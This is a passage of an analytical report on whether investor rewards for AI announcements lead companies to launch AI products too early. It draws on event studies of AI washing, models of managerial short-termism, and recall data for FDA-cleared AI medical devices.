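*Research in Commotion*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper by Paul Soto (2025), seems at first to contradict Li. Soto scored the earnings calls of 4,589 companies, including technology companies, by how closely they resembled computer science research. A language model converted each passage of a call, and the abstracts of the most cited computer science papers of the previous three years, into lists of 384 numbers representing their meaning. Soto then measured how close the passages were to the abstracts. A call's "AIR Index" is the average closeness of its passages.

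A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with an abnormal return 0.24% higher by the day after the call. The estimate rises to 0.84% when Soto compares only calls by the same company in the same year and adjusts for the earnings surprise. It is about 0.9% after both three and 30 days. It then falls to 0.5% by day 60, which is only marginally significant, and to 0.2% by day 90, which is indistinguishable from zero.

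Soto also counted how often people on the call said "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The frequency of these terms had no significant effect on returns over any of these periods.

The results for Tobin's Q are similar. When the index was one standard deviation higher, Q grew about 2 percentage points faster that year and somewhat faster the next, but not after that. The buzzword count again made no difference.

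Soto concludes that investors value "meaningful AI integration" rather than hype. The evidence that they don't reward hype is stronger than the evidence that they value real integration, because the index still measures what people say. The index has some connection to what companies do, since growth in capital spending was about 1 percentage point higher for roughly a year after the index rose. But Soto found no effect on productivity or employment over three years. The comparison papers also come from computer science as a whole, so a company could score well by sounding technical about something other than AI. Soto's examples of the index's rise before 2016 include a cancer drug company that described its "big data approach" to biology.

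Li and Soto can both be right, because Soto counts buzzwords, while Li counts a passage only if ChatGPT judges that it describes the company's own investment in AI and a need for skilled staff. Such a passage may well sound substantive to investors, whether or not the company has the staff. Investors could therefore ignore bare mentions of AI but respond to detailed claims, even if they can't check them on the day. The estimates are also compatible, since Soto's margin of error allows a gain of up to about 0.2% per standard deviation of buzzwords, and Li's allows a gain from talk as small as 0.1%.

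If this is how investors behave, a manager gains little by repeating "AI" but can gain for a month or two by describing a project convincingly. The quickest honest way to do this is to have a real project. A manager without one would have to invent details that employees, customers or regulators could later contradict.

### Chinese companies

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, ran a similar test on about 2,300 Chinese companies outside finance and information technology, using 45,128 firm-quarters from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each company's rhetoric by how often AI terms appeared in its reports and presentations, and raised the score if the charts were vague. An AI model that can read images judged whether the charts showed specifics, such as a system's design or accuracy, or just generic illustrations.

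To measure investment, Wen and Guo combined the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and similar assets, and the share of its pay that goes to technical staff. This measure is broader than Li's count of AI jobs, and some of it may have little to do with AI.

As in the US, rhetoric did not predict later investment within a company. Among companies that had difficulty raising money, more rhetoric preceded slightly less investment. Wen and Guo label a firm-quarter as AI washing if rhetoric was in the top 30% for its industry and investment over the next year was in the bottom half. The label fits 12.4% of firm-quarters, which the paper takes as a sign of how common washing is. But 15% (30% × 50%) would get the label by chance if rhetoric and investment were unrelated, so companies with a lot of rhetoric were somewhat more likely than others to be in the top half for investment.

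The short-run reward was larger than in the US. A one-standard-deviation increase in rhetoric was associated with an abnormal return of about 1.2% over the seven days around the earnings announcement. After 180 days, rhetoric had no significant association with returns overall, while a one-standard-deviation increase in investment was associated with a return nearly 5% higher. Among companies labelled as AI washing, a one-standard-deviation increase in rhetoric was associated with a return about 7% lower.

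The 7% loss should be read with caution. Wen and Guo describe their event date both as the earnings announcement and as the day when the media or a regulator first exposed the company. A fall after an exposure would be much less surprising than one after an earnings announcement. They also predict a gain lasting three to six months and a loss in the six months after that, but their main tests cover only seven days and 180 days. Like Li's, their label depends on investment after the call, so companies whose business was deteriorating are more likely to get it.

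The timing of the reversal is uncertain. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference presentation with its own measure of AI washing, reports that investors overvalued companies that engaged in it for the first three quarters after the disclosure. That is longer than the fade in Soto's data and closer to the timing of the reversal on Li's poster.

### Allbirds, blockchain and the dot-com names

Investors occasionally reward an AI announcement with a very large rise in share price. In April 2026 Allbirds, a struggling maker of wool sneakers, said it would sell its shoe business for 39 million dollars and rent out computing power for AI instead. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 582% in a single session and lost most of that gain within weeks.

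In June, Allbirds changed its name to Smartbird and hired Nadia Carlsten, formerly of Amazon's cloud computing business, as chief executive, according to The News International's *Allbirds rebrands to Smartbird* (2026). The shares jumped more than 50% on the morning of the announcement before falling back. By then, Constantin writes, the company had doubled its financing to $100 million but had no infrastructure or customers.

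Allbirds is weak evidence about companies in general. Its valuation had fallen from $4.1 billion in 2021 to a tiny amount for a listed company, and modest buying can move the share price of a company that small. It also announced the sale of its main business at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole jump. Finally, it planned to sell AI computing, which investors have recently valued far more than adopting AI. The case does show that a plan alone can multiply a share price for a few days, long enough for some shareholders to sell.

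It closely resembles Long Blockchain, a small drinks company that changed its name from Long Island Iced Tea in December 2017, during a cryptocurrency boom. Its share price nearly tripled that day. The blockchain business never got going, and Nasdaq delisted the company the following year. Some companies seem to move from one fashion to the next. Wen and Guo found that the Chinese companies they labelled as AI washing had also talked more than their industry peers about blockchain and the metaverse a few years earlier.

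A study of the dot-com boom is better evidence than either case because it covers many companies. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau looked at companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, and those with hardly any internet business gained about as much as real internet companies. The gains did not reverse in the months that followed, but those months came before internet shares crashed in 2000.

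## Why would a reward for announcements lead managers to launch too early?

If a company's shares rise because its chief executive described an AI project in detail, the easiest way to get another rise is to describe another project. Launching one costs money and risks a public failure. Li's finding that talk about AI did not predict hiring suggests that many companies don't act on what they say. A reward for announcements could therefore produce a lot of AI washing and no extra injuries, unless something pushes companies to launch what they announce.

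### From the announcement to the launch

The simplest reason is that an announcement can commit a company to a launch date. Suppose a company tells investors in January that its diagnostic system will be in hospitals by September, and its shares rise. By August the share price already reflects the expected launch, so launching on time would raise it little further, while a delay would lower it. If testers then find a fault that would take nine months to fix, investors who hear of the delay can't tell whether the fault is small or the whole project is in trouble. Because the company announced the date before it knew the test results, its managers must now either launch with the fault or delay and accept a fall in the share price.

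Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, suggests that managers who overstate their company's AI tell themselves the claim will attract the capital they need to make it true. Once they have raised the money, they need a product to show for it.

A live demonstration lets investors see a system work, but it is a poor test of safety. A system that makes a dangerous error in one case out of 100 has an 82% chance of completing a 20-case demonstration without one. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without an error. Still, a successful demonstration will make it harder for engineers to persuade their managers to allow another six months of testing.

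Analysts also ask for numbers, and for a young product the obvious number is how many customers use it. A hospital that installs the system adds one to that count whether or not the system has been tested. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, show how investors' attention to a number like this can distort a company's strategy. In their model, a manager divides effort between increasing sales and improving the profit on each sale, and investors can't see the division. Investors learn most about a manager's ability from the results the manager is working hardest on. If they believe the company is pursuing growth, they give sales more weight, which gives the manager a reason to keep pursuing growth. Slower sales would disappoint investors, so the company waits too long to turn to costs and then turns too sharply.

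The paper's example is Amazon. Until about the end of 1999, analysts valued the company almost entirely on growth, but by March 2001 a Lehman Brothers analyst was calling for higher gross margins. Neither the example nor the model concerns safety, but testing has the same disadvantage as cost-cutting did at Amazon in 1999, because it takes effort and adds nothing to the number investors are watching.

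A competitor's launch can create a deadline even for a company that has made no promises. Ju gives the example of Google, which sped up its plans to add text generation to its products and launched Bard in 2023 in response to ChatGPT. Investors are only one source of this pressure, since a privately owned company would also worry about losing users.

### Why managers would act on today's price

The reward matters only if managers care about today's share price even when it is about to change. Many economists have doubted that caring about the share price would make managers neglect the long run. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that an investor who sells next month still gains from a project that pays off in ten years, because the buyer pays for the expected profits. By that logic, nine more months of testing should raise the share price if they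 make the product more valuable.

The economist Jeremy Stein replied that shareholders know less than managers do. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988) argues that if profits dip for a good reason, shareholders may mistake the dip for bad news, and a raider can then buy the company for less than it is worth. To prevent this, managers boost current profits at the expense of the long run.

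Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the problem remains even if investors aren't fooled. In this model, a manager can add an amount *b* to this year's profit by giving up *c(b)* next year. The first dollar costs 1 + *r*, where *r* is the return that shareholders require, and each further dollar costs more. Outsiders see the profit but not the borrowing. The manager sells a fraction π of his or her shares at this year's price, keeps the rest, and borrows from next year until

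$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is how much investors raise their forecast of future annual profits when this year's profit is a dollar higher. A manager who sells no shares stops boosting this year's profit when the last dollar costs 1 + *r* dollars next year, which is also best for the company. If *r* is 10%, the manager sells 10% of the shares and $\alpha_0$ is 0.3, the right-hand side is 1.59. The manager then gives up $1.59 next year for the last dollar of profit this year, even though the company loses whenever that dollar costs more than $1.10.

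Investors expect this and subtract the usual borrowing from the profit they see. Managers then have a reason to keep borrowing, because if a company stopped, its profit would fall, investors would still subtract the usual amount, and its shares would be undervalued. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all could commit to cooperating. Something similar could happen with AI. If investors assume that companies launch a system as soon as it runs, they will conclude that a company which spent an extra nine months testing took that much longer to build its system.

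The model applies only to sacrifices that outsiders can't see. Investors notice when a company cancels a factory, so managers gain little by it. Stein's examples of less visible investment include extra staff time spent on clients. Testing is similar, because it consists mostly of salaries and waiting, and outsiders seldom learn how many cases the testers ran. The argument is much weaker where a regulator publishes the test results.

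Stein also explains why a rise in share prices on news of an investment doesn't prove that managers are patient. Managers who insist on a 59% return will announce only excellent projects, which investors should welcome. So even if event studies had found a large reward for AI announcements, that would not have settled whether managers neglect the long run.

Stein's managers try to look more profitable than they are. Managers may also cater to investors, which means doing whatever investors currently overvalue. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, model a company that investors overvalue by a proportion α. The mistake fades at a rate *p*, and shareholders sell at a rate *q*. A manager who serves those shareholders will spend a dollar on a project whose true value is only 1/γ dollars, where

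$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha q}{q+p}$$

If the overvaluation is 20%, *p* is 1 and shareholders hold their shares for a year on average (*q* = 1), γ is 1.1 and the company will accept projects worth as little as 91 cents per dollar spent. If shareholders hold for ten years on average, the minimum is 98 cents.

Polk and Sapienza tested this on US companies from 1963 to 2000. They used high discretionary accruals as a sign of overvaluation. These accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting choices rather than cash. When a company's accruals were one standard deviation higher, it invested about 7% more than the average. The link was stronger at companies that spent a lot on research, which are harder to value, and at those whose shares traded often. Companies that invested unusually heavily later had low returns. The results held when Polk and Sapienza left out companies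 that had issued shares, so cheap capital doesn't explain them.

Accruals are an imperfect sign of overvaluation because an expanding company also builds up inventories and unpaid invoices, which count as accruals, and the adjustment for sales may not remove all of that. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that a temporarily inflated share price can change what companies build as well as what they say. It doesn't address whether such a price also changes how long they test.

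### Following rivals

Managers also worry about how they compare with other managers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that a manager who cares about their reputation in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore sound private information. For example, a manager whose rivals have launched has a reason to ignore bad results from the company's own tests. People will tend to blame the technology if the company launches and its product fails along with everyone else's, but they will blame the manager if the company waits and its rivals succeed.

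Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to receive similar evidence, so that agreeing with others would look like a sign of ability. In a later comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that Scharfstein and Stein's model produces herding without this condition, except in degenerate cases. But herding can also delay launches, because managers who fear failing alone have a reason to wait if no rival has launched. Herding therefore explains why launches bunch together better than it explains why they come too early.

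Ju measured the pressure from rivals at 3,862 US companies from 2011 to 2023 by comparing competitors' accumulated research and development (R&D) spending with each company's own, giving closer competitors more weight. Ju then ranked each company among its peers, in tenths, on two things: how much its annual report said about its current AI investment, and the share of its employees with AI skills. The difference between the two ranks shows how much higher the company ranks on AI disclosure than on AI staffing.

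When the pressure was one standard deviation higher, the gap was 0.78 tenths wider, a modest effect given the gap's standard deviation of about 5.3. The effect remained when Ju tested whether the pressure caused the gap by using R&D tax credits in other states, which lead competitors there to spend more but don't directly affect the company's own R&D.

Talk about AI rose more than AI staffing, so Ju concludes that peer pressure encourages AI washing. The rise in staffing may matter more for safety, because it suggests that companies under pressure also build more AI, and that at least some of the pressure affects their products. The study doesn't measure when those products came out or how well the companies had tested them.

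Executives say they fear falling behind, but most surveys that ask about this come from companies that sell AI or advice on it. The best independent survey is *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks. They questioned 734 US financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The strongest motive for investing in AI was more efficient production, which averaged 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4 (*Internet Appendix*, 2026). But the survey didn't list keeping up with rivals or pleasing investors as motives, so it doesn't show how much they matter.

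More than 40% of the companies surveyed had not invested in AI in 2025, and 42% of those called the technology too immature. They may have meant that it wasn't useful yet rather than unsafe. The median company in the survey had 118 employees, and most companies of that size have no share price to worry about.

Surveys of larger companies suggest that some of the pressure comes from boards. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI, surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors in 2026. Sixty-one percent of the chief executives said their boards were pushing AI too fast, according to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*, though they may prefer to blame the board. BCG also reports that directors with less confidence in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think the company was moving too slowly. Directors who can't judge whether a system is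 ready are poorly placed to insist on more tests.

In another survey, BCG's *AI Radar 2026*, half of 640 chief executives believed that their job stability depended on getting AI strategy right. That could make a manager either hasty or careful. Fortune's (2025) report on a poll for Dataiku, an AI software company, likewise describes chief executives as fearing blame if they move too fast and replacement if they move too slowly. Only a minority report outright pressure. According to State of AI, a website that summarizes BCG's results, 23% in the United States and 3% in India felt they had to act on AI or risk falling behind.

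### A launch nine months early

A small gain in the share price can change the decision about when to launch. Suppose a company can launch a medical AI system now, or in nine months after more testing. Launching now earns an extra $10 million and briefly raises the company's market value by $20 million. It also raises the chance of a failure that does $300 million of harm from 2% to 10%, so the expected harm rises by 8% of $300 million, or $24 million.

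The company may not have to pay for all of that harm. If it pays for a share *s*, launching early changes its long-run value by 10 − 24*s* million dollars. This is a gain if *s* is below about 42%, so a manager who cared only about long-run value would launch early only in that case.

Now suppose the manager puts a weight of 0.4 on today's share price and 0.6 on long-run value, perhaps because he or she is about to sell 40% of his or her shares. Launching early then pays the manager if

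$$0.4 \times 20 + 0.6\,(10 - 24s) = 8 + 0.6\,(10 - 24s) > 0$$

which is true whenever *s* is below 97%. With no gain in the share price, the 8 disappears and the limit falls back to 42%.

Between those limits, the manager launches early even though it costs the company money in the long run. If the company bears 60% of the harm, for example, its long-run value falls by $4.4 million, and patients and others outside the company bear another $9.6 million of expected harm, for a total loss of $14 million. The temporary $20 million doesn't offset any of this loss, because investors who buy at the higher price lose what the sellers gain.

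The limit depends heavily on how much the manager cares about today's price.

| Weight on today's price | Early launch pays the manager if the company bears less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% of the harm |
| 0.1 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 77% |
| 0.4 | 97% |
| 0.5 | Pays even if the company bears all of it |

It also depends on whether the share price rises at all. For a company worth $10 billion, a $20 million gain is a rise of 0.2%, close to the average in the study of customer-service chatbots. If an early launch instead brought the European study's average fall, about $18 million, the manager in the example would wait even if the company paid for none of the harm. But the example depends on the extra gain from launching now rather than nine months later, which event studies of adoption, including these two, don't measure. A manager who could sell shares at the same high price in nine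 months would have much less reason to hurry.

The most important assumption is that investors can't see whether the company finished testing. If they could, they would subtract the company's share of the extra expected harm from today's price, making it less attractive for the manager to skip the tests. This is the argument for disclosure rules, while liability rules work by raising *s*. The example works even if investors aren't naive. As in Stein's model, they may suspect that every company cuts its tests short and value all of them lower as a result, including a company that finished testing.

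The example also assumes that the manager knows the odds and cares only about money. A real manager might underestimate a 10% risk after years of work on the product, which would make an early launch more likely. A manager who dreads injuring patients, or expects to be fired after a failure, would be more careful than the formula implies. And a company that can't pay $300 million will go bankrupt before paying in full, so it may bear much less than the share the law assigns to it.

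### The cost of waiting

So far the example has left out the benefit to users. Suppose that nine months of earlier access is worth $20 million to them, beyond what they pay. Launching early then brings $10 million to the company and $20 million to users but adds $24 million of expected harm, so society is $6 million better off than if the company waits.

A careful company might wait too long to launch, because it pays for the injuries that its system causes but can't collect the full value of the injuries that the system prevents. If the company had to pay for all of the harm and its shares didn't rise, launching early would cost it $14 million, and the manager would wait. A temporary rise in the share price could do some good here by pushing the manager toward the early launch that society needs. The rise would be enough if the company paid for less than 97% of the harm.

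In this example, an early launch is good for society if it is worth more than $14 million to users and bad if it is worth less. The company will usually be the first to estimate that value, and it has an incentive to estimate high. An outsider can't easily check the estimate, because the tests that the company skipped would also have measured how much the system helps. The benefits and the harm may also fall on different people. A faster launch of self-driving cars helps the passengers who want them, but some of the extra risk falls on pedestrians who never chose to ride in one.

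A small supervised trial avoids part of this dilemma. It gives some patients early access, limits the damage if the system fails, and produces the evidence needed to decide whether to extend access to everyone else. But a trial in two hospitals adds only two to the customer count, so a manager trying to impress investors may still prefer the full launch.

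## Are AI medical devices from listed companies recalled more often, and why?

In the United States, AI medical devices from companies listed on a stock exchange have had about ten times as many recalls per device as those from other companies. This is the most direct statistical link between investors and unsafe AI products, but it is weak evidence that investors cause the higher recall rate, because listed companies seem to sell more units of each device and may make more of the scanners and other machines that are recalled far more often than software.

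### How AI devices reach the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of low risk, powered wheelchairs of moderate risk and implantable pacemakers of high risk. The maker of a high-risk device normally needs premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually needs only "510(k) clearance", for which it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Laboratory tests and a written comparison are often enough to show this, and the maker does not have to test the device prospectively on people.

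Nearly all AI devices take the easier route of 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with an older device. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 had this clearance. The older device may contain no AI, and FDA rules allow the comparison even if its maker has since recalled it.

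Many companies run clinical studies anyway. The FDA's public documents mention a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices, though only 12 of those studies were identifiably randomized trials. For another 218 devices the documents state that there was no such study, and for the remaining 180 they don't include this information. The manufacturer therefore largely decides how much to test on patients, and a company in a hurry can legally skip a trial that a careful outsider would want.

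### Ten times as many recalls per device

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. The study counts each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a device can have several. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

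Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls would be expected if companies launched before they had finished testing, but the newness of most AI devices also raises the share of recalls that come early. Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) report in *PROACTIVE-AI* that more than 80% of the AI devices on the market in July 2025 had received clearance in the previous five years. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its fifth year by 2024.

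AI devices have not had an unusually high recall rate overall. Lee and colleagues estimate that 8.2% have a first recall within five years. Dubin and colleagues found a recall rate of 10.7% among all 28,246 devices that received 510(k) clearance from 2008 to 2017, and about 16% in radiology, where most AI devices are used. Those devices had up to 12 years on the market in which to be recalled, so the comparison somewhat favors the AI devices.

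The difference between listed and other companies is much larger. Listed companies made 53.2% of the AI devices but had 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. The counts in this table are calculated from those percentages.

| | Listed companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 505 | 445 |
| Recall events | 167 | 15 |
| Events per device | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Devices with at least one recall | 45 or more | 15 or fewer |
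| Share of devices with a recall | At least 8.9% | At most 3.4% |

The last two rows are limits rather than estimates. Other companies had only 15 recall events, so at most 15 of the 60 recalled devices were theirs and at least 45 came from listed companies.

Lee and colleagues also compared the odds of a device having any recall, meaning the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without one. After adjustment for clinical validation, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, the odds were 5.9 times as high for listed companies' devices as for others (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). If the adjustment made little difference, this corresponds to a recall rate of about 10% for listed companies' devices and 2% for the others. The odds were also 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7).

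Listed companies accounted for 53% of the devices and 92% of the recall events, but some press reports misstate these figures. This Week Health's *Most of AI-Enabled Medical Device Recalls Came From Public Firms, Says JAMA* (2025) gives listed companies a "92% recall rate compared to 53% for private firms", apparently following a Healthcare Brew article that makes the same mistake. At a 92% recall rate, listed companies would have had about 465 recalled devices, but all companies together had only 60. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) wrongly gives the 53% as a share of recalls, while MedTech Dive reports both figures correctly.

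### The case for investor pressure

Lee and colleagues suggest that the gap "may reflect investor-driven pressure for faster launches" and call for further study. One of them, Tinglong Dai, told Healthcare Brew that investors want to see new AI devices cleared and rolled out "year after year". The study has no data on share prices, executives' pay or how long companies spent on testing, so it does not test this explanation.

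The odds ratio of 5.9 adjusts for clinical validation, so it compares the odds of recall for listed companies' devices with the odds for other devices of the same validation status. If investor pressure explains the remaining gap, it must work in some way other than the most obvious one, which is making companies skip validation. It might, for example, shorten software tests or lead companies to run weaker studies that still count as validation.

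Lee and colleagues also report how often validation was missing among recalled devices: 40% at privately owned companies, 77.7% at established listed companies and 96.9% at smaller listed ones. These percentages exactly match counts of recall events (6 of 15, 80 of 103 and 62 of 64, which add up to 182). They can't be percentages of devices, because no whole number out of 60 or fewer gives 77.7%. The pattern seems to fit the hypothesis, since small listed companies often need to raise money and so have most to gain from impressing investors, but a few devices with many recalls each could account for most of the 96.9%. The percentages also leave out devices that had no recall, so finding out whether listed companies validate less would require the share of all their devices that lack validation.

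The unlisted companies in the comparison have investors too. A start-up that relies on venture capital may be in more of a hurry to get clearance than a large listed manufacturer, because its next round of funding could depend on it. If so, the gap in recall rates between listed and unlisted companies would understate the total effect of investors, although it could still reflect the effect of being listed.

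In one well-documented dispute, patients accuse Acclarent of rushing AI into TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added the AI in 2021. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 since. A patient who had a stroke after surgery alleges in a lawsuit that Acclarent wanted AI "as a marketing tool" and lowered its safety standards to launch it sooner. Acclarent denies this, and its current owner says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims.

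Even if the allegations are true, they are weak evidence about the stock market. This kind of marketing targets surgeons and hospitals, and a sinus device could hardly move the share price of a company as large as Johnson & Johnson.

### Sales, reporting and repeat recalls

A widely used device is more likely to be recalled even if it is no more dangerous. Suppose two devices have the same fault, which shows up once in 10,000 uses. If the first has been used 1,000 times, there is about a 10% chance that anyone has seen the fault. If the second has been used 100,000 times, the fault will have shown up about ten times, and the manufacturer will probably have had to act. Dubin and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers could readily adjust for frequency of use, and Lee and colleagues don't adjust for it either.

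Listed companies seem to have more units in use. Lee and colleagues' totals imply that an average recall covered about 10,500 units at listed companies and 1,500 at others. A few very large recalls dominate these averages, so the typical difference may be smaller. But if hospitals use listed companies' devices several times as much as other companies' devices, the heavier use could explain a large part of the gap in recalls.

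Time on the market matters for the same reason. Lee and colleagues adjust only for whether a device was cleared before 2020, so they treat one from 2005 the same as one from 2019. If the older devices come mainly from long-established listed manufacturers, those companies have had more years to find faults.

Listed companies may also be better at finding and reporting problems. They tend to have larger departments for handling complaints, and a listed company that conceals a fault risks shareholder lawsuits as well as action by the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 943 reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths involving AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, and Babic and colleagues warn that the manufacturers of those devices may be especially diligent about reporting.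 If diligence also leads to more recalls, a high recall rate is partly a sign of good safety practice.

Recalls are also concentrated in a few devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists 113 recalls of 40 AI devices. One device had 27 of them, and the three devices with the most recalls had 46 in total. A few frequently recalled devices at listed companies could therefore account for much of the tenfold difference in recalls per device. They can't explain all of it, because the share of devices with any recall was at least 2.6 times as high at listed companies.

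In the PROACTIVE-AI study, the manufacturer's identity was among the three best predictors of whether a device had a recall. That would fit the idea that a few companies have most of the problems, but the evidence is weak. Grasel and colleagues used a language model to fill in missing details, mainly for recalled devices, so their prediction model may have identified recalled devices by their filled-in entries.

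### Scanners and software

The FDA's list of AI devices includes both programs that read X-rays and entire CT scanners with AI built in. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware (29 of 239), but only 2.1% of those that were software alone (14 of 664).

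After adjustment for other characteristics, the combined devices had 4.45 times the hazard of recall, which is roughly the chance of recall per month on the market. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is 1.92 to 10.66. Lee and colleagues' model doesn't include whether a device is combined, and its adjustment for medical specialty captures little of this difference because radiology contains both the scanners and the programs that read the scans.

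Hardware could explain part of the gap between listed and other companies if listed companies make most of the machines, which seems likely because scanners are expensive to build. Ren and colleagues have no data on which companies are listed, but the recall rates they report can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. If listed companies made 80% of the machines and 53% of all devices, the hardware alone would give them a recall rate of 6.1%, against 3.2% for other companies, or an odds ratio of about 1.9. At the extreme, if they made every machine, the rates would be 7.1% and 2.1%, and the odds ratio would be about 3.5.

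Hardware alone therefore can't produce an odds ratio of 5.9. But a ratio of 3.5 is within Lee and colleagues' margin of error, and a moderate hardware effect combined with heavier use could explain the whole gap without any pressure from investors.

Some of the recalls in Lin and colleagues' list have nothing to do with AI, such as those for a probe handle that might crack, a faulty lock that prevented scanning, and grease that caused marks on images of the head. But Lin and colleagues attribute 75% of the recalls to software. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 46% of 162 recalls to software, compared with 9% for other 510(k) devices. Another 23% of the 162 were still under investigation.

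These findings don't contradict Ren and colleagues' result, because a scanner runs a lot of ordinary software as well as AI. Lin and colleagues' examples of software faults include a system that could show another patient's images when comparing scans and one that was slow to start. Testing the AI on more patients' images might not have revealed either fault, though other tests before launch should have. A recall for faulty software can therefore indicate a rushed launch even if the AI worked well.

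### Missing clinical studies

In the raw counts, the recall rate was three times as high for devices without a clinical study as for devices with one, but Ren and colleagues' model gives a much smaller difference. The estimates below are for a typical radiology machine from North America with built-in software and no safety reports against it.

| Clinical study | Devices recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year | 95% credible interval |
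|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 13 of 505 (2.6%) | 3.7% | 1.2% to 12.7% |
| Stated that there was none | 17 of 218 (7.8%) | 4.9% | 1.6% to 16.8% |
| Not stated | 13 of 180 (7.2%) | 5.4% | 1.6% to 19.2% |

Devices whose documents don't show whether a study was done had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with a study, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues describe this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1. Under the more usual 95% standard, the data are compatible with no difference.

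The true effect of a clinical study may still be larger than the model's estimate. Ren and colleagues' method shrinks small effects toward zero to avoid false alarms, which is sensible with more than 30 candidate factors and only 43 recalled devices. The model also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after launch. If a company skips a study and so misses a fault, the fault will tend to lead to such reports and then to a recall. Adjusting for the reports therefore removes part of the missing study's effect from the estimate.

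Lee and colleagues' odds ratio of 2.8 has the opposite weakness, since it may partly reflect the effect of hardware. Manufacturers can often get a new scanner cleared based on laboratory tests, so the devices without clinical studies may include many of the machines with high recall rates. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but they don't establish how many.

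### A recall is not an injury

Under FDA rules, a recall is the removal or correction of a product that the agency considers to violate the law. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls voluntarily. As Healthcare Brew notes, a recall can be anything from a quick software update to complete market withdrawal, so minor fixes and dangerous failures count equally in recall totals.

Even the FDA's severity ratings are an imperfect guide to harm. Dubin and colleagues describe a metal hip implant whose recall was rated in the middle category but which did much more damage to public health than a surgical stapler whose recall was rated in the most serious one. They also found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of devices with 510(k) clearance, although premarket approval requires a clinical trial. Devices that need approval are riskier to begin with, and the FDA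 watches them more closely, which presumably explains the difference. Comparing recall rates between listed and other companies may mislead in the same way.

Known injuries from AI devices are few, though many probably go unreported. For 691 AI devices, Lin and colleagues found 458 reports of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. They classed the recalls of only four of the 40 recalled devices as involving harm to patients. Babic and colleagues found two reports labelled as deaths, both involving the same blood glucose monitor, but according to the reports the device was not to blame. If a wrong reading leads a doctor to miss a tumor, the error may never be reported to the FDA, because nobody traces the missed diagnosis back to the software. None of these studies compares injuries at listed companies with injuries at other companies.

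### Comparing companies before and after they list

A better study would follow the same companies before and after they joined a stock exchange. This would control for lasting differences between companies, such as whether they make scanners or software. But companies usually list when they are growing fast, so their sales and recalls would probably rise anyway. To address this, researchers could compare companies that completed a share offering with similar companies that withdrew a planned one because the stock market happened to fall. They could also study companies that investors bought out and took off the exchange, to test whether recalls fall after delisting.

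A study comparing recall rates would need to count recalls per unit in use or per scan, separate machines from software, and give serious faults more weight than minor ones. Sales figures are hard to get because manufacturers don't have to publish them for each device.

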